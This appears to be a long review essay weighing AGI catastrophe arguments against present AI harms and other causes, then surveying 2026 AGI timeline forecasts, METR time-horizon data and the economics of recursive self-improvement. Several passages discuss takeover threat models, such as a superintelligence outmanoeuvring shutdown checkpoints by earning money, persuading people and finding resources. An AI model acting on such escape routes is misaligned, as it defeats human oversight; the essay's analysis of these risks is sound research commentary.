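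Their reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A system that only gets better at designing itself may well remain stuck behind the same obstacles, but Alexander is worried about a system that gets better at nearly everything, including dealing with the people who put the obstacles there.

It therefore matters how much better than people AI could become. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess, at which computers far outperform people. They suggest that trained people may already be close to the best possible performance in areas such as forecasting and persuasion, where chance limits how well anyone can do. Alexander and his colleagues agree that there are limits but see no reason for them to be at the human level. They compare this assumption to concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles per hour because the fastest human runs at that speed.

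Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant a biological limit. They argue that we can do far more than our distant ancestors because we have better tools, now including AI. So they compare AI alone with trained people who use AI, and progress in AI can improve both. This is a good reply as long as the people still contribute something. In chess, as they acknowledge, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. If many more tasks become like chess, people may remain in charge without being able to tell whether the AI's advice is good, and the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend will be harder to keep.

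Alexander and his colleagues accept that such control is valuable while AI is close to human level. But they compare relying on it against a hostile superintelligence to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The critics also object that Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay. Narayanan and Kapoor left it out because much of it is classified and needs a separate analysis, but the omission leaves a large gap in their argument against treating AI as an emergency, because governments that fear falling behind militarily may refuse to slow down.

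The two groups also disagree about what to do when nobody knows the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too poorly grounded to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. Alexander and his colleagues answer that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. They note that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well, and that in early 2020 some people dismissed a COVID pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

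Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong. If it is, they think it is more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong", especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. So a reader who gives their view an 80% chance of being right can't assume that it would be only slightly wrong in the other 20% of cases. Better incident reporting would still be useful in those cases, but a policy of encouraging open models might do serious harm. Alexander and his colleagues consider Narayanan and Kapoor about 75% allies because the two groups support many of the same policies, and the groups later wrote a joint article on what they agree about.

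### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks both sides leave out too much. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also turn more information than any person could handle into something people can act on. A price, for example, lets a buyer respond to conditions across the economy without knowing what they are. Drawing on the statistician Cosma Shalizi, Farrell argues that we have been living through a "Slow Singularity" since the Industrial Revolution, in which vast impersonal systems have repeatedly remade how people live. Such changes are slow partly because people fight over who will benefit from them. beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) quotes a later essay in which Farrell and Shalizi criticise writers who treat AGI as a magical solvent for human institutions. Farrell agrees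 with Narayanan and Kapoor that a sudden takeover is not the main concern, but he says that, as computer scientists, they have few specific arguments about what AI will do to society. He would look to social scientists for those arguments, although he doesn't think they are ready to provide them. For someone choosing what to work on, his view makes AI important now, whether or not AGI ever arrives.

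## The case for putting present harms and other causes first

Farrell cares about AI now because it is changing who holds power. Some researchers go further and say that reducing the harm AI already does should come before any work on AGI. Others would put problems such as malaria and factory farming ahead of both, because they think these do more damage and are easier to reduce. Both groups put those who are suffering today ahead of those who might suffer later, but they would spend money on different problems.

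### Harms that AI does now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, rejected the letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

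They objected that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build products that enriched a few firms. They also said synthetic media was spreading prejudice and making information less reliable, and that power was becoming concentrated among very few people. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring such harms is a privilege some people don't have.

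The statement also criticises the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" because such language makes the machine sound responsible, when a company decided to build and sell it. DAIR therefore wants laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold them responsible for what their products produce. It also wants the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what AI systems produce.

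In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". A bank, employer or immigration agency chooses the system, and the people it judges often don't know it exists. Those who find out may have no way to see how it works or challenge the result. *Artificial Power* argues that more than a decade of such systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice has made these people less secure and the organisations more powerful. It is less concerned with whether ChatGPT is useful than with whether OpenAI should have unaccountable power.

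Brennan and colleagues also stress how often AI fails at basic tasks, a point that is less persuasive now that the best models have reached gold-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad problems. But most of their argument still holds. For example, a hiring system that works well for the employer can still leave a rejected applicant with nobody to appeal to.

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that AI leaders advertise superintelligence instead of discussing how unreliable their systems are, and that they want to police themselves to escape liability under existing law. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that warnings of extinction make poor marketing, because they invite pauses that would cost the companies money. In a CNN interview described in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced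 to a National Security Issue*, Gebru also argues that talk of future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from discrimination and corporate power.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, is more conciliatory. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to treating AGI as inevitable. A government that assumes AGI is coming will ask how to make it safe, and may forget to ask whether people want it or who should be allowed to build it. They also hold that a benefit to one person can't simply cancel a violation of another's basic rights. Much of their group's work is concrete, such as a check of language models' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, which found that the safeguards did not properly recognise and protect regional candidates.

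These critics mostly compare AI's harms with one another, so they don't show that someone should work on AI rather than on malaria. If they are right, a person who has already decided to work on AI should probably study hiring software or data centres before superintelligence.

### Certain victims and proven remedies

People who put global health first can point to deaths happening now and to tested ways to prevent them. Bed nets are the usual example. Researchers have given nets to some villages and not others, then compared how many children died. A donor can therefore know roughly what her money will do, and if a programme stops working, she can find out within a few years and fund something else.

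Work on AGI rarely offers such feedback. If a donor funds safety research and no catastrophe follows, she can't tell whether the research prevented one or none was coming. She can check whether a technique makes today's models behave better, but she has to guess whether it will work on much more capable ones. Many well-meant programmes have proved to do nothing when tested, so it is reasonable to worry about a field that can't run its most important test.

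The argument supports some causes better than others:

- **Global health** fits it best. The victims are known, several remedies have passed trials, and researchers can count the results.
- **Climate change** is already measurable, and wind and solar power demonstrably replace fossil fuels. But much of the benefit of cutting emissions today comes decades later, so it depends on forecasts. These rest on well-tested physics, which forecasts about AGI lack.
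- **Pandemics** certainly happen, as COVID-19 showed, but nobody knows when the next one will come or how bad it will be. Vaccines work, yet preparing for a new disease is still a form of insurance.
- **Animal welfare** has tens of billions of farmed animals as its present victims, for anyone who thinks their suffering counts. An inspector can check whether a farm has got rid of its cages, though it is harder to measure how much better the animals feel.

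Someone who insists on proof will therefore favour global health and be wary of AGI work and much pandemic work. If she makes an exception for pandemics because they have happened before, she has accepted that a forecast can justify spending money. Her disagreement with people who put AGI first is then about how good their forecasts are, a much narrower question that evidence can help to settle.

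AI is also certainly harming people now, but the remedies are less proven than bed nets. Researchers can show fairly easily that a hiring system discriminates, but it is harder to show that a disclosure law would make employers stop, because countries that pass such laws differ in many other ways from those that don't. Advocates can reply that people are entitled to an explanation or an appeal even if no trial shows that it improves their lives. That is a good reply if the aim is to protect rights, but it won't persuade a donor who ranks causes by measured results.

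Requiring proof also favours problems that are easy to measure, which may not be the most important ones. Nobody could have run a trial of ways to prevent nuclear war in 1962, but it was still worth preventing. So a lack of proven remedies is a reason to expect less from each dollar spent on AGI, but it doesn't show that the money is wasted. How much less depends partly on the cost per life saved and on how one treats small probabilities.

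### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics say that worrying about extinction is itself harmful because it draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday for this reason. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords has given a similar warning, although it accepted that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out. The article adds that rich countries' fears may be least relevant to poor ones. In Kenya, for instance, misinformation was doing harm before language models existed.

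In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms as a formal argument and test it. According to the argument, such talk has four effects that distract from those harms: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

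Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite evidence that funding for AI ethics groups held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

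One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, so readers may want to check the reasoning carefully. Most of it holds up, but steady funding doesn't rule out distraction, because it might otherwise have grown faster. The Californian veto is also an awkward example. The governor complained that the bill's focus on large models overlooked dangers from smaller ones, which suggests that the two concerns can compete for lawmakers' attention, even though present harms took priority that time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible.

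Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing. Later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

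The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on average ratings. "Significant" means the result passed the usual threshold after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | not comparable | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | not comparable | +0.12 |
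| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should show clear falls, but only one figure is negative. In Study 2, participants who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with a corrected P value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This fall did not appear in the larger third study. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

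This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but it doesn't show what years of such headlines would do. It is also little evidence about institutions. A participant can worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two groups, and a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the rest. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI, but the article's main results concern only capability, likelihood and impact.

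Hoes has since stated the finding modestly, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets them better. It treats them as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

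There is little evidence that concern about existential risk has diverted institutions from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk was under discussion in the White House and 10 Downing Street in 2023. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. But showing that this money was diverted from present harms would require knowing where it would have gone otherwise. A funder that lost interest in AI safety might well spend the money on bed nets rather than on audits of hiring software. Distraction is more plausible for staff and lawmakers' time, because the same few people who understand AI can work on either problem.

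Even people who fear AGI may have reason to talk more about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This finding is useful for choosing a campaign message, but it isn't evidence about which problem is more important.

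### Could ordinary precautions be enough?

Critics also argue that AGI needs no special effort, because sensible people will prevent the worst outcomes anyway. Swoboda and colleagues examine two versions of this argument.

One version of this argument is that AI becomes dangerous only through human frailty, when people are careless, greedy or badly informed. We already have good reasons to correct those faults, and doing so would reduce the risk of catastrophe without studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that better regulation and more careful design would remove many dangers, but they argue that we may need to study catastrophes to find out which faults matter most. A disaster could also come from combining the work of many researchers, even if each piece was harmless on its own. If that and every other accident with technology counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce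 frailty is too vague to act on. People may also not be able to correct their faults well enough, and a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to undo.

In the other version, people would have to build an AI, give it control of resources, automate the economy and perhaps connect it to weapons before it could threaten humanity, and they could stop at any of these steps. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice is not to build a doomsday computer. Others expect a superintelligence to protect us because it would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as we need plants for oxygen.

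Swoboda and colleagues separate checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. They doubt the later ones would work, because a system far better than us at planning and persuasion could earn money, influence people and find its own resources before anyone decided to switch it off. The earlier checkpoints are more promising, and people who fear AGI want to use them too. The 2023 letter asked companies to stop at such a point. But someone has to notice the checkpoint and persuade competing companies to stop there, so the argument ends up supporting work on AGI.

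These replies work best against people who accept that superintelligence is possible. They give no reason to reconsider to someone who thinks it is impossible or centuries away. They also don't show that the risk is large enough to outrank other causes.

### Attempts to reconcile the camps

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* calls it a mistake to treat the two sets of problems as disconnected. The later *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one connection, arguing that today's systems could make other existential risks worse even if nobody ever builds AGI. For instance, if AI-generated falsehoods make it harder for governments to cooperate, those governments may handle the next pandemic or nuclear crisis badly.

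*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops the idea furthest. It distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence quickly takes over and ruins everything, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse permanently.

Her example is set in 2040. AI has flooded public debate with fakes, attackers exploit insecure household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this ends civilisation. But then an AI-driven attack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and governments that nobody trusts can't restore order. Riots spread, regional conflicts grow into wars, and the damage may become irreversible.

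Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. That makes a worldwide collapse easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and connections also help people send aid and share vaccines. The scenario describes how such a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh herself calls for simulations to test the idea.

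If she is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and both camps should want it. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that watch for harms building up in different sectors, as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks. But her argument covers only harms that can add up to a collapse. An applicant whom a biased system rejects is wronged even if society stays stable, and people who care about the applicant for her own sake may not want to justify their work by its effect on extinction.

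Ordinary risk management offers a less ambitious compromise. A hospital tries to prevent patients from falling, which happens often, and also prepares for a fire, which may never happen. Its managers can compare how likely and how serious each danger is, and divide their effort accordingly. AI's dangers could be handled in a similar way, without anyone having to decide which kind is the real one. Loi and colleagues are open to such methods as long as they still take justice and autonomy into account. They think agreement will remain impossible while longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future lives, because the result will outweigh any present harm.

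People who disagree about extinction risk can probably agree on laws more easily than on budgets. The DAIR statement asks companies to disclose how they build their models, and Amodei wants companies to let in outside evaluators. A law could require both, and the two sides could campaign for it together, though they would still have to argue about who gets grants.

### How short timelines change work on other causes

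Someone who stays with another cause still has to think about AGI if she believes it may come soon. How much AGI would affect a project depends mainly on when the project's benefits arrive.

In the illustrative forecast given earlier, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, a 35% chance of arriving in the five years after that, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. Bed nets handed out next year will do most of their good before AGI could matter. A vaccine that will be ready in 2036 is more likely to be made redundant by AGI. If AGI always made the vaccine redundant on arrival, the vaccine would have only a 40% chance of being useful. If AGI did so only half the time, the chance would be 70%.

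If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow steps, even the second figure may be too low. Suppose AGI arrives in 2033 and designs a better vaccine overnight. If trials and approval still take eight years, patients get it in 2041, five years after the vaccine that people were already developing. So a malaria researcher who expects AGI soon shouldn't automatically abandon her project. She might spend less time on tasks that AI will soon do for her, and more on preparing trial sites and getting treatments to patients.

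Other causes would change in different ways. If AI makes it easier to design dangerous pathogens, people working on pandemics should hurry to improve screening and stockpile protective equipment. Animal campaigners might prefer a ban that takes effect in three years to a stronger one in 2045. They might also try to influence how AI systems treat animals, in case those systems eventually run farms or advise governments.

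Climate policy shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Some AI leaders suggest that AI will help the climate more than its energy use harms it. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if solutions such as commercial fusion come too late or don't do enough. If a government delays cutting emissions because it expects AGI to help, and AGI is late, it can't take back the carbon dioxide it has released. If it cuts emissions and AGI then produces cheap fusion, it has wasted some money, which is a much less serious mistake.

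## The dispute over when AGI will arrive

A government that delays cutting emissions because it expects AGI is relying on a forecast, and well-informed forecasters give dates decades apart. Some of the gap comes from forecasters defining AGI differently or using different numbers to summarize similar beliefs. The rest is real disagreement about how quickly AI can improve, and several forecasters changed their minds about that in November 2026.

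### Kokotajlo's forecast and Ord's

Ord's March 2026 Forethought essay used as an example a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would match or beat the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. He thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side.

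These numbers are consistent because the distribution has a long tail. AGI can't arrive in the past, but it could take many decades, so the later years add up to a lot of probability even though no single one is likely. Kokotajlo could truthfully answer "2028", "2030" or "some time in the next 25 years", though these sound like different forecasts. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for AGI arriving in the next term, because that is the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

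Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands the forecast and replies, "you have no idea when it will happen". He admits that this reply undersells the forecast, but he prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five. Many news outlets similarly misread the title of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note that November explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

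Ord's own forecast is later and wider:

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| What has to arrive | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | about 2029 |
| 50% chance by | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% chance by | after 2050 | about 2126 |

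Kokotajlo and Ord were forecasting different events, and Ord's requires AI to have already changed the world. If AI that matched top experts took three years to double the rate of progress, the difference in definitions would explain only three of the eight years between their medians. Kokotajlo gave his event a 28% chance of happening by early 2029, and Ord gave his about 10%.

People also emphasise different parts of the same distribution. Those who hope for or fear AGI say it could transform the world within a few years, while more cautious people say 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord believes both statements.

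But some forecasts can't be reconciled in this way. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Such AI could presumably do all remote work, so at least one of these forecasts is badly wrong about the pace.

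### What current forecasts are forecasts of

Four groups publish forecasts that people often quote side by side. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in November 2026, and Zvi quotes the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* gives the survey's results.

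| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | Date made | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over all of AI research | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
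| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 | None |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 | None |
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 2023 | No major disruption to science |

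The two Metaculus questions had similar numbers of forecasters, but their answers are four years apart. Different definitions of AGI can evidently produce a gap that large even when forecasters don't disagree about AI.

Some forecasts also rest on conditions that make AGI sound closer than a plain forecast would. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so their median without the condition would be later. The AI Futures Project's forecasters predict how fast AI could advance if nobody held it back, so a treaty that delayed AGI until 2040 would not prove them wrong.

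Even after these corrections, the AI Futures Project thinks AI may match top experts within about a year, while the expert panel expects something similar to take decades. The panel answered before this autumn's evidence appeared, and the AI Impacts survey is even older, so some of those experts may have changed their minds. But the experts also disagree about whether the evidence shows what it seems to.

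### Whether better test results mean better work

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence for early dates. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system completes about half the tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

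*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reproduces METR's chart of time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Horizons doubled about every seven months over the longer period and about every four months in 2024 and 2025. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours at 50% success, a limit the best models have reached.

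Even a perfect measurement of AI's time horizon would not show how long that horizon must be before AI can replace people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness and are unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder required from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the forecast date forward by about six months.

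Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. In September and November 2026, OpenAI released figures on how often AI completes tasks of different lengths for its staff, and Google has released similar figures. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The OpenAI estimate already includes an adjustment in AI's favour, because some of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google one.

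METR had expected some gap because it timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even a large gap need not delay AGI for long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the horizon on real work would reach today's benchmark estimate in about 20 months if it doubled every four months, or in five years if it doubled once a year. The rate of growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap, and Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

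This is the best evidence for later dates, because it measures the work that AI would have to take over to speed up its own development. But as AI improves, staff may give it harder tasks of the same length, so its success rate could barely change even as it becomes much more useful. METR avoids this problem by using fixed tasks, but these leave out much of the messiness of real work. A few months of company data isn't enough to show which measure is more accurate.

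How AI learns may partly explain the gap. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that training by trial and error works best when a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In most jobs, several answers may be acceptable, colleagues give conflicting feedback, and results take months to appear. So even spectacular progress on problems with checkable answers is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy than it seems.

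### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AGI could still come early if AI became good enough at AI research to help remove its own remaining weaknesses. Company figures suggest that AI already contributes to this research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of its researchers, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. These figures show that staff use AI far more and that its judgment is improving, but they don't measure how much it speeds up research.

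The AI Futures Project tries to turn such evidence into a date. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought the current speed-up could be as low as 1.04. In that case the extra speed is only 0.04 and, at the same growth rate, doesn't reach 19 until spring 2030.

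Two other methods, based on METR's horizons and on AI companies' revenue, produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. This agreement is a fairly weak reason, because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs.

On 5 November METR published stronger evidence, based on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

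Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected a Superhuman AI Researcher around 2030 but now expects one in 2027. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that progress would accelerate as it has. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes the prediction of a government overthrow by May as an outlier view. Even among people who fear extinction, most think such risks are years rather than months away.

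METR's evidence is weaker than these reactions suggest. Its central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi finds the acceleration convincing, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump in ability and no change in the rate.

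The cause is also uncertain. METR is confident that Anthropic did not get these gains by increasing training compute, the computing power used to train models, faster than before. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be right, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would have helped others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

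Asking staff how much AI helps them doesn't settle the dispute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

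### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find further improvements, but later improvements take more effort because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. If a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by 12%, progress accelerates on its own, but if it raises the flow by only 8%, progress slows unless companies add staff or chips.

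Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the result is greater than 1:

**return to research × effect of AI's capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI's capability > 1**

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven ECI points, which makes the last quantity about 6.5 in their units. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

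Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point actually raises engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since said that AI makes them four times as productive. If the gain was zero then and is fourfold now, each point raises productivity by about 9%, compounded. The researchers think this is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

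By the same arithmetic, staff would have to become about nine times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. They reported a larger gain, 12-fold, to METR in the autumn, but this is their own estimate, and it covers more ECI points because the models were stronger. It doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it suggests that the 9% figure could soon be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to grow.

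An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, the total would fall only by half, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in skills that are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, than in broader ones. A company could then have AI that improves itself rapidly on benchmarks but still does poorly at much of the work people do.

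### Chips, data and reliability

Computing power may be the hardest limit to overcome. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a cluster costing $1 trillion would be close to the most the US economy could sustain. If companies reach that point around 2030 without building AGI, the chance of it arriving in any given year may start to fall. Local opposition could slow them sooner. It stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

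Better algorithms may not make up for a shortage of chips. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only with a great deal of computing power. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips, so many might have to wait to run their experiments.

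Data could be a limit too. Companies can filter their training text only once, and people have to write many of the exercises that teach AI to do office work. But AI may learn to write good exercises itself. Lifland adds a little time to his forecasts because of data limits, but he doesn't treat them as a barrier.

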